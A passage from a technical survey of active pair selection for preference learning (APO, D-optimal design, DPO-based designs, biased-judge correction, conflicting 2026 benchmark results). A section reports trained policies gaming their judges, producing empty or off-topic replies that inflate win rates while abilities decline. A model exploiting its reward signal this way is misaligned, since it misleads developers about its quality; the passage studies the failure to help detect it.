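Suppose there are two features and $V$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 4, which is what 100 comparisons in the direction $(1,0)$ and four in the direction $(0,1)$ would give. The uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ in the first direction and $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ in the second. One more comparison in the second direction would lower its uncertainty to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, while one more in the first would lower its uncertainty only to about 0.0995.

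The formula does not contain the estimated weights, so it does not depend on how close two scores are. If the estimated weights were 0.2 and 2.2, a pair that differs by $(1,0)$ would be nearly tied and already well measured, while a pair that differs by $(0,1)$ would have a wide gap and five times the uncertainty.

Real verdicts give less information than direct measurements because they show only which response won. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) corrects for this under the Bradley–Terry model. Each comparison enters the data matrix as $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0099 when one side wins 99% of the time, so 25 of these lopsided comparisons give about as much information as one even comparison in the same direction. The paper compares this to chess, where a game between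 a world champion and a beginner shows little about either player. Including the factor at least doubles every standard error in the example.

The uncertainty measure depends on the quality of the features. If the language model gives two very different responses almost the same feature vector, the measure gives their comparison low uncertainty even if nobody has compared a similar pair. *RewardUQ* (2026) suggests that most work on uncertain rewards could have done better by starting from models already tuned for reward modelling.

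### Active Preference Optimization

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, turn the uncertainty norm into a procedure for spending a budget of $n$ labels. Their method, APO, works as follows:

1. Set the estimated weights to zero and the data matrix to $\lambda I$, a small multiple of the identity matrix that ensures it has an inverse.
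2. For each prompt, compute the uncertainty norm for every pair of its responses and keep the most uncertain pair.
3. Among these pairs, send the most uncertain one to the labeller.
4. Refit the weights to all verdicts so far by maximum likelihood, with a limit $S$ on the length of the weight vector.
5. Recompute the data matrix with the new weights, counting each comparison by $p(1-p)$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget is spent.
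7. Average the weights from all rounds. For each prompt, the final policy gives the response with the highest reward under this average.

In earlier work, Mehta and colleagues chose only one of the two responses this way and drew the other at random. Das and colleagues object that the random response nearly always loses, so labelling the pair provides little information.

Their guarantee concerns the reward that the final policy loses, compared with the best response, on the prompt where it does worst. With high probability, this loss is at most of the order of

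$$d\,\sqrt{\kappa/n},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The expression leaves out logarithms and a factor that depends on $S$. Halving the bound takes about four times as many labels. The constant $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$. It is 4 if all comparisons are even and about 150 if rewards can differ by 5, which makes the bound six times as large.

The proof relies on how APO picks pairs to label. The loss on any prompt is at most the uncertainty of one reward difference times the error in the weights, measured on the scale of the data matrix. In every round, that uncertainty is no larger than that of the pair APO chose, because APO always chooses the most uncertain pair. The chosen uncertainties cannot stay large for long, since labelling each pair shrinks the uncertainty in the direction it covers.

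Das and colleagues also construct a case in which choosing prompts at random fails. There are $m$ prompts with two responses each. The feature difference between the first and second responses is $(1, 0)$ for all prompts but one, and $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ for the remaining prompt. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the first response scores $\alpha/2$ higher on every prompt. They set $\alpha = 2\log(m-1)$, so labellers pick the better response with probability $1 - 1/m$.

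With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, random selection has at least a 98% chance of both missing the exceptional prompt and receiving only correct verdicts. In that case, the weights that best fit the labels, within the limit on their length, are $(\alpha, 0)$. These weights rank the two responses to the exceptional prompt in the wrong order, and the policy loses 9.2 units of reward on that prompt. APO would select the exceptional prompt by its second query, because one verdict on an ordinary prompt makes the direction $(1,0)$ less uncertain. One correct verdict on each kind of prompt is enough to recover the true weights exactly.

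This result depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt. The random learner makes a mistake on one prompt in 10,000, so its average loss is less than 0.001. APO's guarantee is also too loose to be useful in this example, because rewards this large make $\kappa$ about 100 million. The bound at 100 labels exceeds 1,000 before constants, although no policy could lose more than 9.2. The example does show that random selection can overlook a rare kind of prompt, which matters if those prompts are important, such as dangerous requests.

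In their experiments, Das and colleagues use a simpler version of APO that selects pairs in batches and leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$. For a test on film reviews, a sentiment classifier labelled 5,000 pairs of GPT-2 continuations. A reward model trained on 5% of the pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with a reward model that used 10% of the pairs, chosen by APO, won 60% of comparisons against a policy whose reward model used a random 40%.

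A second test used the model gemma-2b and dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset (Anthropic-HH). APO again won 60% of comparisons, this time with the same number of labels. Das and colleagues had deliberately built a training set with many near-ties, in which 56% of pairs had a reward gap below 1, compared with about 43% in the source dialogues. They expected random selection to do badly on such data, so APO's margin may be smaller on an ordinary dataset.

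Selecting pairs in batches can make the labels redundant. The simpler version computes all uncertainties once per batch and takes the highest. With the data matrix from the earlier example and a batch of ten, it could pick ten pairs that all differ by $(0,1)$. By the time the labeller reached the tenth, the uncertainty in that direction would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.28. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) identify this redundancy as one reason earlier attempts did no better than random selection, and add a term that rewards variety among the prompts.

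Shen and colleagues recommend another remedy, D-optimal design, which chooses the batch that maximises the determinant of the data matrix. For a single comparison, this amounts to the same rule as before, because adding $z$ multiplies the determinant by $1 + \lVert z \rVert_{V^{-1}}^2$. In the example, the determinant rises from 400 to 404 for a comparison in the first direction and to 500 for one in the second. For a whole batch, the design also discourages overlap, because each further comparison in the same direction multiplies the determinant by less.

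### Asking only where the answer is in doubt

APO can use labels on a pair whose reward difference is uncertain in size even when its sign is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026) start from this weakness in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They aim to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a pool with as few labels as possible. A pair is settled once the confidence interval for its reward difference excludes zero, however wide the interval is.

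Suppose the interval in the eight-response example extends two standard deviations on either side of the score gap. For A and H it runs from 1.9 to 8.1, so the order is settled. For A and B it runs from −2.6 to 3.6. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule picks the pair that maximises

$$\text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated gap}|,$$

which is the distance the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. This gives 2.6 for A and B, 1.3 for A and F, 0.8 for C and D, and −1.9 for A and H. The rule picks A and B, the pair with the most expected information in the earlier table.

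They compare the greedy rule with APO's on an example with $d$ unrelated pairs. One pair has a small true gap $\epsilon$, and the rest have a gap of 1. The number of labels needed to settle a pair is proportional to one over the square of its gap. APO spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair receives as many as the hardest one needs, and the total grows as $d/\epsilon^2$. The greedy rule stops labelling a pair once it is settled, so its total grows as $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, APO needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

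Zhao and Jun also present a second algorithm with a guarantee for every instance of the problem. It looks for the best way to divide the labels among the pairs. If $\lambda_z$ is the share that goes to pair $z$, and $H(\lambda)$ is the data matrix per label with the factor $p(1-p)$ included, the objective is

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\, \max_{z}\, \frac{\lVert z \rVert^2_{H(\lambda)^{-1}}}{(z \cdot \theta)^2}.$$

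Standard designs use only the numerator, the uncertainty. The denominator gives priority to pairs with small true gaps. These gaps are unknown in advance, so the algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the weights, computes the best division of labels for the pairs that remain open, collects the labels, drops every pair whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold, and halves the threshold. At the end, it collects all the labels from these rounds again, because the confidence intervals are valid only if earlier verdicts did not influence which labels went into the final estimate.

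This algorithm ranks every pair correctly with high probability, and the main term in the number of labels it uses is proportional to $\rho^*$. Zhao and Jun prove that no reliable method can improve on this term by more than a constant factor and logarithmic factors. The constant factor grows with the largest true gap and is about 19 for a gap of 5.

The remaining terms are too large to be practical. The algorithm begins with a warm-up phase to get a first estimate of the weights. For 100 pairs, 15 features and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for this phase requires more than four million labels, whereas Zhao and Jun used 75 in their experiment of this size.

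That experiment directly tests choosing pairs by close scores. Of the 100 artificial pairs, 60 had wide gaps and varied feature differences. The other 40 had small gaps and shared one additional direction. A rule that always picked the smallest estimated gap kept selecting these 40, yielding little information about the rest, and it settled far fewer pairs than any other method. Zhao and Jun's algorithm settled the most at about 10,000 and 20,000 labels. They counted a pair as settled using the criterion their algorithm is designed to meet, which gives it an advantage.

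A test of the greedy rule on Anthropic-HH trained only a linear reward on features from a small Gemma model. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five other methods, including APO and random selection. D-optimal design did well early and then levelled off, while picking the closest scores started slowly and almost caught up. The greedy rule also did better when the trained reward models chose the best of eight responses and two larger reward models judged the choices. Its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals in these tests included zero.

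Whether small gaps deserve so much attention depends on what the labels are for. Settling a preference of 55% to 45%, like the one between C and D, takes about 400 verdicts at 95% confidence, yet a policy gains only 0.2 units of reward by choosing the better response over the other. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should rank all responses correctly, not just find the best one, but they leave open how much its accuracy affects the policy trained with it.

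### Choosing pairs for the policy that DPO will train

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, judge a set of comparisons by the policy trained on it. They consider a developer who generates many responses per prompt and must choose all the pairs before seeing any labels, as is common when an outside team does the labelling. The developer draws $n$ pairs from a probability distribution $D$ over all possible pairs, has them labelled and trains a policy on them with DPO. The problem is to find the $D$ that leads to the best policy.

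The answer depends on two matrices, the design matrix $\Sigma_D$ and the Fisher information $I$ of the best policy. The design matrix serves as the data matrix and is the average of $gg^\top$ over pairs from $D$, where $g$ describes how the pair's implicit reward gap changes with the policy's parameters. For a linear model, $g$ is $\beta$ times the feature difference. The Fisher information measures how strongly a small error in each direction would change the policy's probabilities. For a linear model, it is the covariance of the features over the policy's own responses.

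Let $J$ be the usual objective, the average reward less the KL penalty. Han and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the DPO policy $\hat\pi_n$ satisfies with high probability

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_n) \le \frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\big).$$

The trace sums the uncertainty in every direction, weighted by that direction's importance to the policy. A lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, has also been proved for any method that learns from the same comparisons, and it holds on average over the parameters that seemed plausible beforehand.

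Suppose two directions have weights of 9 and 1 in $I$, and every comparison covers one of them by one unit. If a share $q$ of the labels goes to the first direction, the trace is $9/q + 1/(1-q)$. An even split gives 20. The best split gives three quarters of the labels to the first direction and lowers the trace to 16, so an even split would need 25% more labels for the same bound. APO would split its labels evenly because it selects comparisons only by uncertainty.

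The matrix $I$ depends on the best policy, which nobody knows before training. Han and colleagues use the reference policy in its place and prove that the resulting design is within a constant factor of the best one. The factor depends on how far the reference policy's parameters are from the best policy's. This substitution lets the developer choose every pair in advance.

$\Sigma_D$ omits the factor $p(1-p)$ that appears in APO's data matrix, so the criterion values a comparison with a nearly certain outcome as much as an even one in the same direction. The bounds remain correct because their constants absorb the difference, but that difference is a factor of almost 40 for a reward gap of 5. In a pool with very bad responses, the criterion could therefore use labels on pairs like A and H.

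In simulations that satisfied the theory's assumptions, the design based on the reference policy did almost as well as the one based on the true best policy. Picking pairs uniformly from the pool needed more labels to do as well. Drawing both responses in proportion to the reference policy's probabilities did worst and hardly improved with more labels, because it kept comparing the same few likely responses. This last method is close to what developers do when they sample two responses per prompt and label them.

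The tests on language models used much weaker baselines. On film reviews, Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on only 175 comparisons. In one experiment, they chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses, and the baseline used the first 175. In another, each prompt had eight responses, and they chose one of the 28 possible pairs, while the baseline used the first two responses. In both experiments, the new design gave higher rewards for the same KL divergence.

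The Anthropic-HH test trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on a selected 50% or 60% of 160,800 existing pairs. GPT-4.1 compared the model's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset, and the new design had a higher win rate than the baseline at all three sampling temperatures. The baseline used the first pairs in the dataset rather than a random sample, so the dataset's order may have affected the result. Neither test includes another active selection method, such as APO.

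### Correcting for a biased judge

All of these methods assume that the verdicts reflect the preferences the developer cares about. If the judge is a language model, selecting informative pairs can make its biases worse. Its errors in opposite directions may cancel out over ordinary pairs, but they may no longer do so over the selected pairs.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, therefore estimate the human reward and the judge's bias together. A comparison in which the better response is also much longer says little about quality if the judge likes long answers, since either could explain the verdict. They subtract this shared part from the information in each design:

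$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^\top.$$

$A$ is the apparent information about the human reward, $D$ is the information about the judge's bias, and $C$ is the overlap between them. If the reward and the bias each have one direction, with $A = D = 1$ and $C = 0.8$, the effective information is only 0.36. Du and colleagues minimise a trace like the one Han and colleagues use, but with $I_{\text{eff}}$ in place of the apparent information.

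Du and colleagues tested the method on human verdicts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, with 17 language models as judges and 15 labelling budgets. The average loss from using the learned policy was 29.1% lower than for the same design without the correction. The method needs some trusted human labels, both to describe the judge's bias beforehand and to anchor the final estimate. They show that a poor description of the bias can cancel or reverse the advantage.

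## Tests of uncertainty-based selection on language models

Two papers tested selection methods on language models and reached conflicting conclusions. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) trained better policies on 10,000 selected pairs than on 60,000 random ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage over random pairs, and its selection method took about 20 times as long. The papers used different selection rules and kinds of candidates, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

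### Nine rules on responses from 30 models

Melikidze and colleagues took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had 30 open models answer each one. The models ranged from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. The pipeline then works through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. An ensemble of 20 small networks scores all 30 responses to each prompt. The average score $m(y)$ is the estimated reward, and the standard deviation $u(y)$ is its uncertainty.
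2. A selection rule picks two responses per prompt.
3. A large model, Qwen3-235B, rates both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The response with the higher average becomes the chosen one.
4. The ensemble trains on the pairs collected so far.

The 20 networks take the same features from a fixed Skywork reward model as input. Two extra terms in their training loss keep their disagreement meaningful. One pulls the scores towards zero, so that a network cannot inflate the standard deviation by scoring every response higher than the others do. The other holds each network near its own random starting point, which keeps the networks from all converging on the same scores.

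Each reward has an upper bound $m(y) + k\,u(y)$ and a lower bound $m(y) - k\,u(y)$, with $k$ equal to 1 or 2. The upper bound on the probability that $y$ beats $y'$ combines the best case for $y$ with the worst case for $y'$:

$$\sigma\big([m(y) + k\,u(y)] - [m(y') - k\,u(y')]\big).$$

The lower bound does the reverse. In the eight-response example with $k = 1$, the probability that A beats B lies between 21% and 91%, and the probability that A beats H lies between 96% and 99.9%.

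The table lists the nine rules and the pairs they would pick in the example. A "draw" gives every response a random score between its lower and upper bounds.

| Rule | How it picks the pair | Pair in the example | Responses rated per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Two responses at random | Any | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses against a random other of the four | Varies | 4 |
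| MaxMin | Highest-rated against lowest-rated of all responses | A and H, if the judge agrees with the scores | 30 |
| DeltaQwen | Qwen3-32B's response over Qwen3-0.6B's | – | 0 |
| InfoMax | Widest interval for the win probability | A and B | 2 |
| DTS | Top response in each of two draws | A and B | 2 |
| MaxMinLCB | Response with the best worst case, against its most dangerous rival | A and B | 2 |
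| DRTS | Top response in one draw, bottom response in another | A and H, or B and H | 2 |
| DeltaUCB | Highest upper bound on the win probability | A and H | 2 |

InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, the problem of finding the best option through pairwise comparisons. InfoMax selects pairs only for uncertainty, while the other two select for strong responses. Melikidze and colleagues designed DRTS and DeltaUCB to select pairs whose responses differ widely in quality instead, following the delta learning hypothesis.

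### Wide gaps beat uncertain ones

To compare the rules, Melikidze and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on each dataset and tested it on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2. They also trained a separate reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. The table gives gains over the starting model in percentage points, along with the judge's average ratings of the chosen and rejected responses.

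| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | Policy, four benchmarks | Policy, without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.75 | 3.81 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 22.4 |
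| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 33.9 |

All three bandit rules led to worse policies than random selection. DTS and MaxMinLCB paired excellent responses with others that were almost as good. InfoMax mostly picked responses from small, older models, whose quality is hard to predict, so even the preferred responses in its pairs were mediocre.

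DRTS and DeltaUCB did about as well as MaxMin while using two ratings per prompt instead of 30. Policies trained on only 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs were better than policies trained on 60,000 pairs from random selection. The reduction in data was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on a full dataset built without active selection.

The method reduces the number of labels needed but does not necessarily save computing time. Generating the responses took about 600 GPU hours, and running the selection loop took 32. Rating all 30 responses per prompt took another 600, so rating only two would take about 40. The label count also excludes the preference data used to train the Skywork model, which helped the ensemble from the start.

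Some of the results in the table are probably too high. Over five repeated runs, the policy gained an average of 11.4 points with DRTS and 10.1 with DeltaUCB, still well ahead of random selection. The reward models gained 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the 27.8 in the single run with random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues had used the benchmark results to choose the ensemble's settings for each active rule from 12 combinations, so the winner's curse may explain part of the drop from the table's results.

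The advantage of DRTS over random pairs also depends on the training loss. With SimPO, DRTS gained 18.1 points and random pairs gained 16.6, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Random pairs with SimPO beat every selection rule with DPO, mainly because of a much higher AlpacaEval score. With IPO, another alternative to DPO, DRTS gained 15.8 points and random pairs gained 12.3.

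It is also unclear how much the uncertainty estimates contribute to the performance of DRTS and DeltaUCB. None of the nine rules pairs the responses with the highest and lowest average ensemble scores. That rule would also need only two ratings per prompt, and if it did as well as DRTS, the uncertainty estimates would add nothing. InfoMax, the only rule that selects purely by uncertainty, did badly at training policies.

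### Active Preference Learning

Oh and colleagues tested Active Preference Learning (APL), a different method from the similarly named APO. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, designed it for DPO. It first ranks prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses, which it estimates from $M$ samples as

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

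The entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many different responses. APL generates two responses to each of the prompts with the highest entropy and computes the gap between their implicit rewards, $|\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)|$. It sends the pairs with the largest gaps to the labeller.

Muldrew and colleagues chose large gaps because the DPO gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward confidently ranks in the wrong order. For a gap of 3, the weight is 0.95 if the labeller disagrees with the policy and 0.05 if the labeller agrees. For a gap $g$ and a probability $p$ that the labeller agrees, the average weight is

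$$p\,\sigma(-g) + (1-p)\,\sigma(g).$$

The average weight of pairs with a given implicit-reward gap exceeds one half, the weight of a pair with no gap, only if the labeller disagrees with the policy on more than half of them. If the implicit rewards were accurate in the Bradley–Terry sense, pairs with a gap of 3 would have an average weight of 0.09. The argument for selecting pairs with large gaps therefore holds only while the policy is often confidently wrong.

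It also does not fully explain the original results, because Muldrew and colleagues reset the model to its starting point before each round of training, which returned every weight to one half. APL may have helped simply because responses with very different implicit rewards are more likely to differ clearly in quality.

The original experiments, by Muldrew and colleagues, found modest gains. They used models with about 800 million parameters and GPT-4 as the labeller, and repeated each experiment nine times. On film reviews, selecting by the implicit reward gap raised the win rate from 76% to 82% with 256 labels, but only from 88% to 90% with 768. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 56% to 60% with 512 labels. Selecting prompts by entropy alone did about as well as random selection.

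A large estimated gap is different from an uncertain one. If the implicit rewards in the eight-response example equalled the scores, APL would pick A and H, APO would pick A and F, and the expected-information formula would pick A and B. A negative result for APL therefore does not count against all uncertainty-based selection. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists several other methods, including one that combines reward uncertainty with variety among prompts. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one method.

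The name of APL's second step, "preference certainty", has been used for two opposite selection rules. Muldrew and colleagues use it for the implicit reward gap and select the pairs where the gap is largest. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CoAct*, tested a rule with the same name that selects the pairs where the gap is smallest. After four rounds with 300 labels each, the smallest-gap rule gave Llama-3-8B an accuracy of 37.3% on school mathematics, compared with 34.6% for random selection. On competition mathematics it scored 11.1%, slightly below the 12.1% for random selection. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, all the selection methods they tested were within 1.3 points of one another on school mathematics.

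### Random pairs in online DPO

Oh and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The policy generated the candidates throughout training. Random selection and APL used the same number of labels and training steps. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and relatively weak reward model, to GPT-5, and included Beaver, a reward model trained for safety.

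They measured the win rate against the starting model, according to the same judge that had labelled the training pairs, and the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and common-sense reasoning. The table gives selected results, with standard deviations over three runs for the accuracy changes.

| Prompts | Model | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, APL |
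|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.56 ± 4.68 | −0.36 ± 0.23 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |

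Random selection had a higher average win rate than APL in 17 of 27 combinations of prompts, model and judge, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. A cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with APL and 9 seconds with random selection. The extra time goes into generating responses that APL mostly discards and computing their entropies and implicit rewards. APL did not save any labels. Had it saved hours of human labelling per cycle, the extra three minutes would have been worthwhile.

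Gemma-2B with the Beaver judge is the clearest exception. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points with random selection and stayed the same with APL. The standard deviation of 15.90 suggests that a single run caused this drop. Two runs that barely changed and a third that lost about 28 points would give almost exactly the average and standard deviation in the table. Oh and colleagues also attribute the result to collapses in individual runs, and suggest that APL may make training more stable for fragile models.

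The evidence for this is weak. Random selection had average losses of more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations, and APL had them in three. For Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with the DeBERTa judge, only APL had such a loss. With three runs per combination, a difference of a few collapses could easily be chance.

### How the win rate can rise while capability falls

Oh and colleagues checked 16 responses at several points while training Gemma-2B with the Beaver judge. Before training, the responses averaged 206 characters. After 200 steps, 10 of the 16 were empty, and after 500 steps all of them were. Meanwhile, the win rate rose from 50% to over 70%.

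The policy wins on a test prompt whenever the judge prefers its response to the starting model's. An empty response to a dangerous request contains nothing harmful, so a safety-trained reward model may well score it above a clumsy or risky answer from the starting model. If that happens on 70% of the test prompts, a policy that never writes anything has a win rate of 70%.

Online training can make the problem worse. Once the policy produces a few very short responses and the judge prefers them, training on those pairs makes the policy write shorter responses. Short responses then become more common among the next candidates, and the judge prefers them again. The DPO loss compares only the two responses in each pair, so it does not directly preserve the policy's other abilities.

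With the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B learned to give answers unrelated to the question. For example, when asked what naphthalene does, it replied that an election had not been rigged. Qwen3-1.7B reached a 98% win rate on harmlessness prompts with this judge and random pairs, but its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points.

Using one judge for both labelling and evaluation hides such failures, because the policy learns to exploit the judge's errors and those errors then inflate its win rate. A second judge helps only if it does not share them. Benchmarks with known answers are a more independent check, but they miss some kinds of damage, such as worse tone or unwillingness to answer. Reading a sample of responses, or tracking their length, would have revealed the empty ones within 200 steps.

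### What could explain the different results

The two tests differed in almost every part of the set-up.

| | Pool of 30 models | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Responses from many other models | Responses from the model in training |
| Selection | Two of 30 responses for every prompt | Prompts by entropy, then pairs by implicit reward gap |
| Labeller | Qwen3-235B | Six judges, from DeBERTa to GPT-5 |
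| Budget | Up to 60,000 pairs, with results from much smaller subsets | 625 training steps with batches of 64 |
| Main outcome | Four benchmarks and a test of reward models | Win rate according to the labeller, and seven benchmarks |

The source of the candidates is the best-supported explanation. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to its 15 largest models, the policy gain from DRTS fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With a pool of the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 9.0 points. Selection by quality gap needs candidates of very different quality, and responses from a single policy vary much less than responses from models of 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Pool size adds to the difference. For normally distributed scores, the best and worst of 30 responses are on average 4.1 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for two responses.

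Uncertainty-based selection can still help when the candidates are on-policy. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) sampled three responses per prompt from the policy and selected 50 pairs per round from 1,000 prompts. They chose the pairs with the least certain reward differences, using an uncertainty norm like APO's but with the gradients of the policy's implicit rewards as features. This gave higher average rewards than random selection for models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, while APL did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. They say that the pairs with large gaps that APL selects expose mistakes early on, but that later the policy already ranks most of them correctly.

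These results suggest that the selection rule matters too. But Lin and colleagues used the same reward model to label pairs and to evaluate the policies, and they did not test for lost abilities. Part of their gain could therefore be the kind Oh and colleagues warn about. Lin and colleagues also note that selection methods tend to perform more similarly on larger models.

The budget may explain why Oh and colleagues could not reproduce the gains that Muldrew and colleagues reported, since those gains were already shrinking as the budget grew from 256 to 768 labels. It does not explain the difference between the two 2026 tests well, because in the 30-model pool even 60,000 random pairs did not match 10,000 selected ones. Label quality is also an unlikely cause, since APL did no better with GPT-5 as the judge.

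The choice of outcome measure affects the size of the gains more than their direction. AlpacaEval contributes about half of DRTS's average gain in the 30-model pool, but DRTS still beats random selection when AlpacaEval is excluded. In the online tests, benchmark accuracy mostly changed by less than two points under either method, so it is more useful for detecting collapse than for measuring improvement.

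Neither group tested DRTS or DeltaUCB on candidates from the policy being trained. Such a test would separate the effect of the selection rule from the effect of the candidate pool. Until someone runs it, a developer who samples from a single policy has little reason to use active selection without first comparing it with random pairs.

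## Choosing the two sampling policies together

Selection methods such as APO and APL choose among responses that one or more models have already written. If a policy almost never writes a certain kind of answer, its pool will rarely contain one to select, and the reward for such answers stays uncertain however many comparisons the developer collects. A developer can instead sample the two responses in a pair from different policies. One is the best policy so far, and the other is chosen to make the comparison informative. The second policy does not have to be good, because nobody will deploy it.

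Xiong and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. They call the first policy the "main agent" and the second the "enhancer". The terms used here are "main policy" and "exploring policy".

### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm assumes a linear reward $r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \psi(x,y)$, as in APO. Write $\psi(\pi)$ for the average features of the responses that a policy $\pi$ gives. Each round has four steps:

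1. Estimate the reward by maximum likelihood from all comparisons so far, including any older dataset.
2. Compute the main policy $\pi_1$, which maximises the estimated reward less the KL penalty.
3. Compute the exploring policy $\pi_2$. Among the policies that satisfy a KL limit, it has the largest uncertainty relative to the main policy.
4. For each of $m$ prompts, sample one response from each policy, have a labeller compare them and add the verdicts to the data.

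After the last round, the developer uses a validation set to pick the best of the main policies.

The main policy does not explore at all. It is simply the best policy for the current estimate. Step 3 uses the same uncertainty norm as APO, applied to average features:

$$U(\pi) = \lVert \psi(\pi) - \psi(\pi_1) \rVert_{V^{-1}}.$$

The KL limit in this step is

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_1) \le c\,U(\pi),$$

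where $c$ depends on how accurate the reward estimate is. The exploring policy may therefore move further from the main policy only if this brings enough extra uncertainty.

Suppose the data matrix again has entries of 100 and 4, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, and the developer considers three exploring policies.

| Exploring policy | Feature difference from the main policy | KL divergence | Cost, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Uncertainty |
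|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.6, 0) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Q | (0, 0.4) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| R | (0, 0.8) | 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

R has the largest uncertainty, but its cost of 0.50 exceeds the limit of 0.40. The algorithm picks Q over P because P differs from the main policy mostly in a direction that the data already cover well.

### Why the best policy satisfies the limit

The policies that satisfy the limit form a confidence set. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this set contains the best policy $\pi^*$ in every round. The proof starts from the value $J$, the true average reward less the KL penalty. Because the main policy is optimal for the estimated weights $\hat\theta$, the value it loses compared with the best policy is

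$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_1) = (\theta - \hat\theta)\cdot\big(\psi(\pi^*) - \psi(\pi_1)\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_1).$$

The first term on the right is at most $c\,U(\pi^*)$, where $c$ bounds the error in the weights. The left side cannot be negative because no policy has a higher value than $\pi^*$. Together, these bounds give the limit $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_1) \le c\,U(\pi^*)$.

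The same equation shows why exploring helps. The main policy's loss is at most $c\,U(\pi^*)$. The exploring policy has the largest uncertainty in a set that contains $\pi^*$, so the loss is also at most $c\,U(\pi_2)$. The main policy is therefore close to the best one when $U(\pi_2)$ is small, and when it is large, the new comparisons reduce it, as in APO. With $d$ features, $U(\pi_2)$ can be large in only about $d$ rounds, up to a logarithmic factor.

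The proof would also work without the KL limit, because maximising over a larger set can't lower the maximum. Xiong and colleagues add the limit so that the exploring policy also converges to the best policy.

### The number of comparisons

Xiong and colleagues prove that, in at least one round, the main policy's loss is no more than about $\epsilon$ once the number of comparisons reaches about

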